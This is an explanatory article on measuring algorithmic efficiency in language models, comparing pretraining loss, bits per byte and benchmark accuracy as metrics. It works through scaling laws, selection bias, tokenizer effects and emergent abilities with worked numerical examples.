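# Loss versus downstream task metrics in measuring algorithmic efficiency

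## What algorithmic efficiency is, and when the choice of metric matters

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to bring an AI model to a fixed level of performance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better network designs, training methods and data reduce the compute needed over time, independently of faster or cheaper chips. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement of this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as a fixed target and found that a 2019 design reached it with 44 times less compute, equivalent to halving the compute needed every 16 months.

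For an image classifier, the measure of performance is fairly obvious: how often it labels test images correctly. Language models can be measured in several ways, and the measured rate of progress depends on which one the analyst picks. This choice became practically important in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record on one of these measures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own record. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also described three drawbacks of using the measure as the basis for a limit.

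### Three measures of a language model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

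Pretraining loss measures how well the base model predicts text held out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 3.91, and the loss is 2.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Kaplan points out that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

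Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of downstream tasks, such as exam questions or code repairs, that a model gets right. The usual example for years was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects. The newsletter Understanding AI reports MMLU scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Guessing would score 25%, and because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

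A composite capability score condenses many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability θ and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(\theta - D)),$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The advantage is reach: two models can sit on the same scale even if nobody ever gave them the same test.

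### The efficiency gain as a ratio

Call everything about how a developer trains a model, apart from the amount of compute, the recipe. For a level of performance p, let C_old(p) and C_new(p) be the least compute with which an old and a new recipe reach it. The efficiency gain is

$$G(p) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(p)}{C_{\text{new}}(p)}.$$

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calls one algorithm two times better than another if it gets the same result with half the compute. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

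The compute-equivalent gain estimates the same ratio in the opposite direction, by finding how much more compute would match the benefit of an innovation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare improvements on unrelated tests, such as ten points on a mathematics benchmark and a 10% drop in perplexity, which have no common unit. They train a model with compute C to get performance p, then apply the innovation at the same C to get a better performance p\*. They then estimate the compute C′ that would have reached p\* without the innovation, and the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Often only a lower bound is available. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools including a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much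 training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks is more than 20.

In the notation above, C′/C is G evaluated at p\*, the new model's level. To find how little compute the new recipe would need to reproduce the old model, evaluate G at p instead. The two values agree if the innovation saves the same factor at every scale. To allow for cases where it doesn't, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. They use "multiplier" only for the value of f at a single point.

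### Why a nonlinear metric leaves the ratio alone

As loss falls, accuracy typically stays near the floor, then climbs steeply and levels off. Algorithmic progress does not necessarily look faster on a benchmark during the steep stretch.

Suppose accuracy is some function g of the loss, that it strictly rises as the loss falls, and that g is the same for both recipes. Then each accuracy a\* corresponds to exactly one loss L\*. A recipe reaches a\* at the moment it reaches L\*, and therefore

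$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}(a^*)}{C_{\text{new}}(a^*)} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(L^*)}{C_{\text{new}}(L^*)}.$$

The efficiency gain does not depend on the shape of g, which can be highly nonlinear. Perplexity, for example, is the exponential of the loss, and it gives the same efficiency gain as the loss does.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, based a method on the same observation. They trained agents on video games, where points are an uneven measure of skill. In the shooter StarPilot, averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes not much more, so a learning curve drawn in points has an uneven shape mostly because of the game's scoring. They replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which any model in the family reaches that score. Stretching or squeezing the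 points scale does not change this quantity. Measured this way, performance followed approximate power laws in model size and amount of play.

### Where the argument breaks down

The choice of metric can still matter if models with equal loss score differently on downstream tasks, if the metric is flat or noisy in the range where the analyst measures it, if the efficiency gain depends on scale, or if the statistical fit assumes the wrong curve shape.

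Unequal scores at equal loss are the most serious of these, because they remove the shared function g. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Post-training can also improve some benchmark scores far more than others. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences, using about 0.31% of GPT-3's training compute. Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, with no gain on many more, so there is no single benchmark figure to compare with the loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*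 (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss also depends on the tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens) and the data, so equal losses from two developers need not mean equally good predictors.

Flatness in g distorts measured efficiency gains even when g is shared. The version of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained needed 90 passes through its training data to reach 79.1%, but it had already reached 78.8% after 62. If AlexNet's creators had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. A difference of 0.3 percentage points, which no user would notice, changes the headline result by about a third. At a true floor or ceiling, there is no meaningful ratio. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is a much better model.

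Sampling noise also causes larger errors in compute estimates where accuracy rises slowly with compute. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If tenfold more compute raises accuracy by 20 points, that error is equivalent to a factor of 1.5 in compute. At 90% accuracy, the standard error falls to about 2 points, but if tenfold more compute now adds only 2 points, the error is equivalent to a factor of ten.

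Scale dependence is a separate problem, because it arises even when loss is the only metric. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of two architectures, the LSTM that was standard before 2017 and the Transformer that replaced it. After subtracting 1.9 from every loss as the part no model can remove, they found that the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. The fitted curves have different slopes, so the gap keeps widening with scale, to about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. A study's estimate therefore depends on the scale at which it compares models, and the choice of metric often determines that scale. A hard benchmark separates only models trained with a great deal of compute, while most data points for an old text-prediction dataset come from small models. Two studies can then disagree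 because they compared models at different scales, even if loss and accuracy don't themselves conflict.

How much this matters varies by case. Hernandez and Brown worried about it for image classifiers, so they checked a second, higher accuracy target and found that efficiency doubled every 17 months, compared with 16 for the original target. At the other extreme, the older method's performance levels off before it reaches the target, and the efficiency ratio is infinite or undefined. New capabilities tend to be closer to this extreme. Hernandez and Brown also suggest that scaling up DQN, a game-playing method from 2013, to AlphaGo's strength at Go could easily have taken a thousand or more times as much compute. Counting efficiency gains only after a system first reaches the target leaves that gain out.

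The analyst's choice of curve can also distort the estimate. Two training runs rarely end at exactly the same level, so most estimates fit a curve and read the gain off it. For example, suppose an old recipe scores 50% with 10²⁴ FLOP, 73% with 10²⁵, 88% with 10²⁶ and 95% with 10²⁷. A new recipe needs ten times less compute at every level, so it scores 95% with 10²⁶. An analyst compares the two at 10²⁶ FLOP and finds a lead of 7 points. If the analyst assumes that accuracy always rises by 23 points per tenfold increase in compute, as it does between 50% and 73%, the inferred gain is 10^(7/23), or about 2. The true gain is 10, so the estimate is off by a factor of five even if accuracy and loss are perfectly matched.

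Some metrics are easier to fit than others, which is a reasonable reason to prefer them. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) compared the average score per game with a variant of chess's Elo rating and found the Elo variant much more predictable as training compute grew.

### An example with numbers

An old recipe, given 10²⁴ FLOP, produces a model with a loss of 2.0 and 50% accuracy on a benchmark. Under either this recipe or a new one, ten times more compute raises accuracy by 20 points. The new recipe reaches a loss of 2.0 with 3.16 × 10²³ FLOP, a reduction by a factor of √10, or half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. It also improves post-training, so its models score 10 points higher at equal loss.

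Measured by loss, the efficiency gain is 3.16. The new model with a loss of 2.0 scores 60% on the benchmark, 10 points above the target. Because a tenfold change in compute changes the score by 20 points, the developer can cut compute by another factor of 3.16, to 10²³ FLOP, and still score 50%. The gain measured by the benchmark is therefore 10²⁴/10²³ = 10. That smaller model has the same accuracy as the old one but a worse loss.

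With b for the bonus in points at equal loss and s for the points that a tenfold rise in compute is worth,

$$\log_{10} G_{\text{benchmark}} = \log_{10} G_{\text{loss}} + \frac{b}{s}.$$

The two gains agree only when b is zero. Otherwise, the size of the disagreement depends on s, which depends on the benchmark as much as on the innovation. If tenfold compute raises the benchmark score by 40 points, the same 10-point bonus brings the total gain to 5.6. If it raises the score by only 10 points, the total gain is 31.6. The bonus can also be negative. If the new recipe lowered the loss mainly by improving predictions of text unrelated to the benchmark, its models might score 10 points lower at equal loss. In the original example, the benchmark gain would then be exactly 1, which means no improvement.

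Both figures are valid: 3.16 measures how much better the developer has become at pretraining, and 10 measures how much less training compute the developer now needs to produce a model that passes this test. Neither measures how much more useful the model is overall. Davidson and colleagues warn that an enhancement with a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be as valuable as five times the compute, because extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything, while many enhancements help in only one domain. Some enhancements also increase inference compute, the compute a trained model uses to produce an answer, which a ratio of training compute doesn't include.

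### Less compute for the same capability, or more capability for the same compute

The comparisons so far hold performance fixed and compare compute, but one can also hold compute fixed and compare performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the reduction in compute the access effect, because it lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and calls the improvement in performance the performance effect. On a graph of performance against compute, better algorithms shift the curve left and up. The leftward shift is a ratio of FLOP, but the upward shift is in the metric's own units, and the invariance argument does not apply to it.

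Measuring progress in percentage points of accuracy can be very misleading. Hernandez and Brown compare a rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% with one from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts errors by a little less than half, while the second cuts them about 500-fold.

The zero and unit of a composite score are conventions. In the model of Ho, Denain and colleagues, adding a constant to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the fit to the data, and neither does dividing them all by some number and multiplying the slopes by it. So a percentage difference between two scores has no meaning. For example, o3 is 17% above GPT-4o on the scale that Lorica quotes, but 42% above it on the paper's own scale, where o3 at its high setting scores 2.51 and GPT-4o scores 1.77.

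Comparisons of differences are somewhat more reliable. OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 no matter how one shifts or stretches the scale, though this still depends on the assumed logistic curve. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares this to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal by construction but need not be equal increases in intelligence.

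The performance gained at fixed compute and the compute saved at fixed performance differ most when a metric is near its ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits have been above 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, as Pilz and colleagues observe, so a better algorithm can add almost nothing to their accuracy, although it may still allow a 99% classifier to be trained with far less compute. To compare an annual gain in points at fixed compute with a halving time for compute requirements, we therefore need to know how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds on that metric and in that range.

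## Measuring progress by pretraining loss

To measure progress by loss, researchers compute each model's loss on text that none of the models trained on, and record how much compute each model used in training. They then fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the training run. They use the formula to calculate how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same loss. The efficiency gain is the compute the older methods need divided by the compute the newer ones need.

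The standard scaling law comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which most people call Chinchilla after its model:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove. Most sentences can continue in more than one way, so even a perfect model could not be certain of the next word.

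Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. Gundlach and colleagues work out that with the best split, and with Chinchilla's constants, reaching a loss of L takes

$$C(L) = \frac{5.4 \times 10^{19}}{(L - 1.69)^{6.5}} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Suppose a later team reaches a loss of 2.00 on the same text with 3 × 10²² FLOP. The formula gives 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP as the compute Chinchilla's methods would need to reach that loss, so the efficiency gain is a factor of 3.6.

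The formula raises the distance between the loss and the floor of 1.69 to a high power, so small errors in the loss matter more as models approach the floor. If the later team's true loss was 2.01, the gain in the example falls from 3.6 to 3.0. An error of 0.01 changes the compute estimate by about 5% at a loss of 3.0, 23% at 2.0 and 76% at 1.8.

The floor is also uncertain, because nobody can observe it directly. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates for web text that range from 1.68 to 2.01. Two teams that fitted the same Chinchilla data got 1.69 and 1.8. For a model with a loss of 1.9, the distance to the floor is 0.21 on the first estimate and 0.10 on the second. Efficiency estimates based on loss are therefore more dependable for middling models than for the best ones.

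### An estimate from 231 published models

In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues used published results because retraining every notable language model of the past decade would have been too expensive. They gathered losses on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which share a test set of Wikipedia articles, and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. For 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they had the loss, publication date, model size and amount of training data.

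The simplest approach is to pick a loss and track how much compute models need to reach it. Ho and colleagues tried this and found that the compute needed to match the loss of Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. The Megatron-LM and GPT-2 comparisons cover overlapping ranges of loss, so the difference probably reflects how few models there were to compare. Image classification has a similar problem. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found halving times from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%.

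Ho and colleagues therefore fitted one scaling law to all the models. They assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying model size and data by fixed factors, which they estimated from the fit. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). Their main fit leaves out the irreducible loss, which they could not estimate precisely from their data, but including it changes the halving time only to 8.8 months.

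Extrapolating the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, though no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The figure covers only pretraining, because Ho and colleagues excluded fine-tuning, prompting methods and search.

A more serious problem is that the fit treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that methods differ between developers, and that developers consider the quality of their own methods when deciding how much to train. Suppose that developers with better methods tend to use less data because they can outperform competitors without more. Models trained on a lot of data will then tend to use worse methods, so the fit will understate how much data helps and attribute too much of the improvement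 to the passage of time.

There is some evidence of this. Ho and colleagues estimate β, the exponent on data, at about 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed. At face value, the rate of progress would be overstated about ninefold, and a halving time of eight months would become roughly six years. Whitfill offers this calculation only as a first pass, and progress could also be understated if the developers with the best methods have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation. Ho and colleagues instead attribute the low exponent to their dataset covering a different range of model scales.

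In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho has since called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's best guess is still that efficiency across all of training, including post-training, improves about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

### Retraining the old methods

An experiment avoids the selection problem, because the experimenter decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new methods on the same web text with the same tokenizer. They compared the LSTM with the Transformer, and also undid a small modern Transformer's improvements one at a time, including its activation function, its way of encoding word positions and its optimizer. Most of these improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7,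 but all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9, so some of the improvements evidently overlap.

Most of the difference between a gain of 7.9 and one of 22,000 seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the early Transformer improves efficiency by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, because an influential rule from 2020 had put too little into data until the Chinchilla study corrected it. Everything else they counted contributes a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year since 2012, and the two scale-dependent improvements make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined gain could be as low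 as 20.

The main reason is the difference in slope between the LSTM and Transformer curves. The remaining loss r (the loss minus the irreducible part) falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. Solving each for compute and dividing gives

$$G(r) = \frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}(r)}{C_{\text{Transformer}}(r)} \propto r^{\,1/0.093 \,-\, 1/0.067} \approx r^{-4.2}.$$

Each 10% cut in the target for the remaining loss therefore raises the measured gain by about 55%.

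This also means that a single invention can look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, gives a hypothetical example in which the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale, with no other improvements in between. The method of Ho and colleagues would still show a tenfold gain over those seven years, or nearly 40% a year.

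The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* converts this into halving times, using figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. The halving time is about 7 months if compute grows as it did historically, and about 13 months if training runs stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the progress in the second case still comes from the switch to the Transformer.

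*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these results as conclusive evidence against the usual model, in which capability is compute multiplied by a factor for algorithm quality. It sketches an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability stagnates once compute stops growing. Epoch AI is less convinced by the results, because they involve extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

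The doubts apply mainly to the size of the effect. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. The direction is more certain, since the gap between LSTM and Transformer widens within the experiments, before any extrapolation. The scale-dependent share could even be larger than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two studies that put it at 7 with 10²² FLOP and 20 with 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute.

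### Why researchers use loss

Despite these difficulties, loss is still the easiest metric for such an experiment, because every token of a held-out text gives a graded measurement, while a benchmark question is only marked right or wrong. Gundlach and colleagues tested on 500,000 tokens. If the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of 3, the average has a standard error of about 0.004, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens are not independent. At a loss of 3.0 on the Chinchilla curve, this corresponds to an error of about 2% in compute. The 200-question benchmark in the earlier example had an error equivalent to a factor of 1.5 in compute, even in its most informative range.

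Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much the noise matters in practice. Across the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the science benchmark ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points. They also tested whether the ranking of small models trained on 25 different datasets predicted the ranking of larger ones. Replacing accuracy with the loss on the correct answer improved these predictions on 90% of the benchmarks and reduced the error of scaling-law forecasts on 73%. These losses were measured on the benchmarks' own answers, so the result supports graded scoring in general more than it supports measuring loss on any particular held-out text.

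Loss can also be used to compare models too weak for a benchmark. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and a full set of runs for one architecture took about 12 hours on older hardware, yet the differences in loss were clear. By contrast, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) scored 49 released models on four multiple-choice benchmarks and found that all of them were at chance when they had to choose an answer by its letter, so accuracy in that format could not have ranked them.

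Loss also takes a long time to saturate. The dataset of Ho and colleagues spans more than eight orders of magnitude in compute on the same two test sets, whereas MMLU scores rose from near chance to near the ceiling between GPT-2 and GPT-4.1. And because developers can measure loss before any post-training, they can judge a change to pretraining without later stages obscuring its effect.

### Tokenizers and bits per byte

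Loss is an average per token, but a token is whatever a model's tokenizer makes it. A tokenizer with longer tokens gives the model fewer and harder predictions, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well. The usual correction is to divide by the number of bytes, which is a property of the text alone. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion as

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2}.$$

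Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, changes natural logarithms into bits. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of English:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Total loss | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model A looks much better per token, with a perplexity of 7.4 against 11.0, but model B gives the whole text a higher probability. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar correction that divides by the number of words.

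Without a correction, the distortion can be large. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes a model given text in a script it was not trained on. Its tokenizer breaks the text into very small pieces, sometimes single bytes, and the longer sequence lowers the perplexity even though the model has not learned the language. Ho and colleagues report that even within English, switching from whole words to parts of words reduced one LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by about 10%, so this change alone would look like more than three years of progress. Their trend seems to hold despite this problem, because models tested on the same text mostly used similar vocabularies. When they added a term for vocabulary size, the halving time was 8.0 months.

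Bits per byte also depends somewhat on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo consider untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With single bytes as tokens, such a model needs 8 bits per byte. With 24,000 tokens averaging four bytes each, it needs 14.6 bits per token, or about 3.6 bits per byte. The score is lower because the tokenizer already reflects which strings are common. For two released tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the untrained scores differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

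They also prove that no metric can have three desirable properties at once: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the last, which seems the right one to give up when measuring algorithmic efficiency, since a tokenizer that makes text easier to predict is part of the recipe. The alternatives can lead to different conclusions. One subtracts the loss of a simple model that predicts tokens only from how frequent each one is. In 56 training runs by Tao and colleagues, vocabularies of about 10,000 to 48,000 tokens scored best on this metric, while the largest vocabulary tried, about 96,000, scored best on per-character loss, which is equivalent to bits per byte on a single text.

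### Context length and the choice of text

Models predict better when given more of the preceding text. Ho and colleagues used published relations between context length and loss to estimate roughly that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. The improvement is real if a new design can use a long context that an older one couldn't, but it is an artefact if one evaluator simply gave the model more text than another did.

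Context length also affects which architecture looks better. Transformers may make better use of long contexts than LSTMs do, and Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so their experiments may understate the Transformer's advantage. Perplexity also depends on the stride, the number of tokens by which the evaluator moves the window at each step. A long stride takes less compute but leaves some tokens with little text before them, which can raise perplexity by about 10%.

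Test text can also leak into the training data. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, and large training sets often contain Wikipedia, so a later model may have been trained on the test articles. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, without enlarging the dataset, cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. At 10% a year, that is again more than three years of apparent progress. The experiment does not show how much of the drop came from memorized articles and how much from general familiarity with encyclopedic prose. Ho and colleagues argue that such effects are mostly noise or one-time jumps, too small to explain a 10% improvement every year.

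Using fresh text prevents leakage, but the loss still depends on how closely the text resembles the training data. A developer who trains mainly on code will get a lower loss on code than on novels, even though the methods are the same. The irreducible loss also varies from text to text. One remedy is to test on many kinds of text. The held-out set in *Byte Language Models* contains 18,523 documents, including books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. However, somebody still has to choose the proportions of the mixture, and a company that publishes losses on text it chose itself may favor its own models without intending to.

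Loss on a fixed text is a poor measure when the training data is what's being studied. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared training datasets from different years, so they used benchmark scores despite the extra noise. They kept the tokenizer and context length the same in every run. Gundlach and colleagues kept the data the same as well, which makes their losses directly comparable but leaves out any gain from better data. They excluded the published estimates for data (a factor of up to 3) and tokenizers (about 1.7) from their total of 3,360 because they judged them too uncertain.

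## How loss translates into benchmark accuracy

A benchmark score comes from the same next-token probabilities as the loss. For a multiple-choice question, an evaluator typically gives the base model the question, compares the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, and marks it right if the correct option has the highest probability. Getting from the loss on general text to the final accuracy takes several calculations, and most of them discard information. If all models shared the same mapping from loss to accuracy, the mapping would not change the efficiency gain, but an analyst with only the scores would need to know its shape to recover that gain.

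### From general text to a right or wrong answer

Pretraining loss averages over every kind of text, so it doesn't show where a model improved. Benchmark accuracy depends much more narrowly on the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. If one model gets better at predicting computer code and another at predicting encyclopedia articles, they can have the same average loss, but the second will probably do better on a history exam.

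When the training data stays the same, the two losses move together closely enough to predict one from the other. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, related them with a shifted power law,

$$L_{\text{task}} = K\,(L_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{train}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}},$$

where the two E terms are the irreducible losses and K and κ are fitted constants. Their predictions held up at 20 times the compute used for the fit. When the mixture of training data varies, one average loss is not enough. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), an accurate fit of benchmark accuracy took losses on more than 200 separate validation sets.

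The probability of the correct answer is the exponential of minus its loss, so for a single question either can be calculated from the other. For a whole benchmark, however, the average loss doesn't determine the average probability. For example, two questions with losses of 1 and 3 have probabilities of 0.37 and 0.05, which average 0.21. If both losses were 2, the average loss would be the same but the average probability would be 0.14.

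The evaluator then compares the correct answer with the wrong ones by calculating its share of the probability on all the available options:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}.$$

This brings in the probabilities of the wrong options, about which the loss on the correct answer says nothing. A model can get better at predicting the correct answer and still start to get the question wrong, as in this invented example with four options:

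| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Probability of the most likely wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the other two together | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Share of the correct answer | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Result | right | wrong |

The later model may have learned which kinds of answer are plausible without learning which one is true. Finally, accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first, so a narrowly correct answer scores the same as a near-certain one, and a near miss scores the same as a hopeless guess.

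In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much predictability is lost at each step between the log-probability of the correct answer and accuracy. For every question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute within each of five model families. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Comparing the correct answer with the wrong options lowered that share to about 40%, which accounted for most of the loss in predictability on this benchmark. Converting the result to accuracy reduced the correlations further.

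They illustrate the problem with a model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, the model is right, but if it is all on one wrong option, the model is wrong. They argue that such shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. Still, benchmark totals can be much more regular than single questions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with one recipe and one data mixture, then fitted logistic curves from measures such as log-probability and evaluation loss to benchmark accuracy. The curves explained more than 95% of the variance.

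### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers call an ability "emergent" when small models lack it and larger ones suddenly show it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose a model must produce an answer of ten tokens, gets each token right with probability p, and earns credit only if all ten are right. Its score is p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the score from 0.1% to 0.6%, a change too small to notice on a benchmark of ordinary size. An equal increase in p, from 0.8 to 0.9, lifts the score from 11% to 35%.

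Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether scoring explains everything. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve tasks. On eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at or near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were the exams MMLU and C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so the loss at which they began to improve did not depend on their size.

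They then rescored the two exams with graded measures, and the threshold remained. One measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. An uninformed model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores improved but never got better than 0.75.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so it comes after the step where Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that most of the predictability is lost. A model may steadily improve at predicting the wording of correct exam answers but only later start to tell them from wrong ones. Until then, the log-probability of the correct answer would improve smoothly while every score that compares options stayed flat. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews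 the literature and concludes that a careful choice of metric removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

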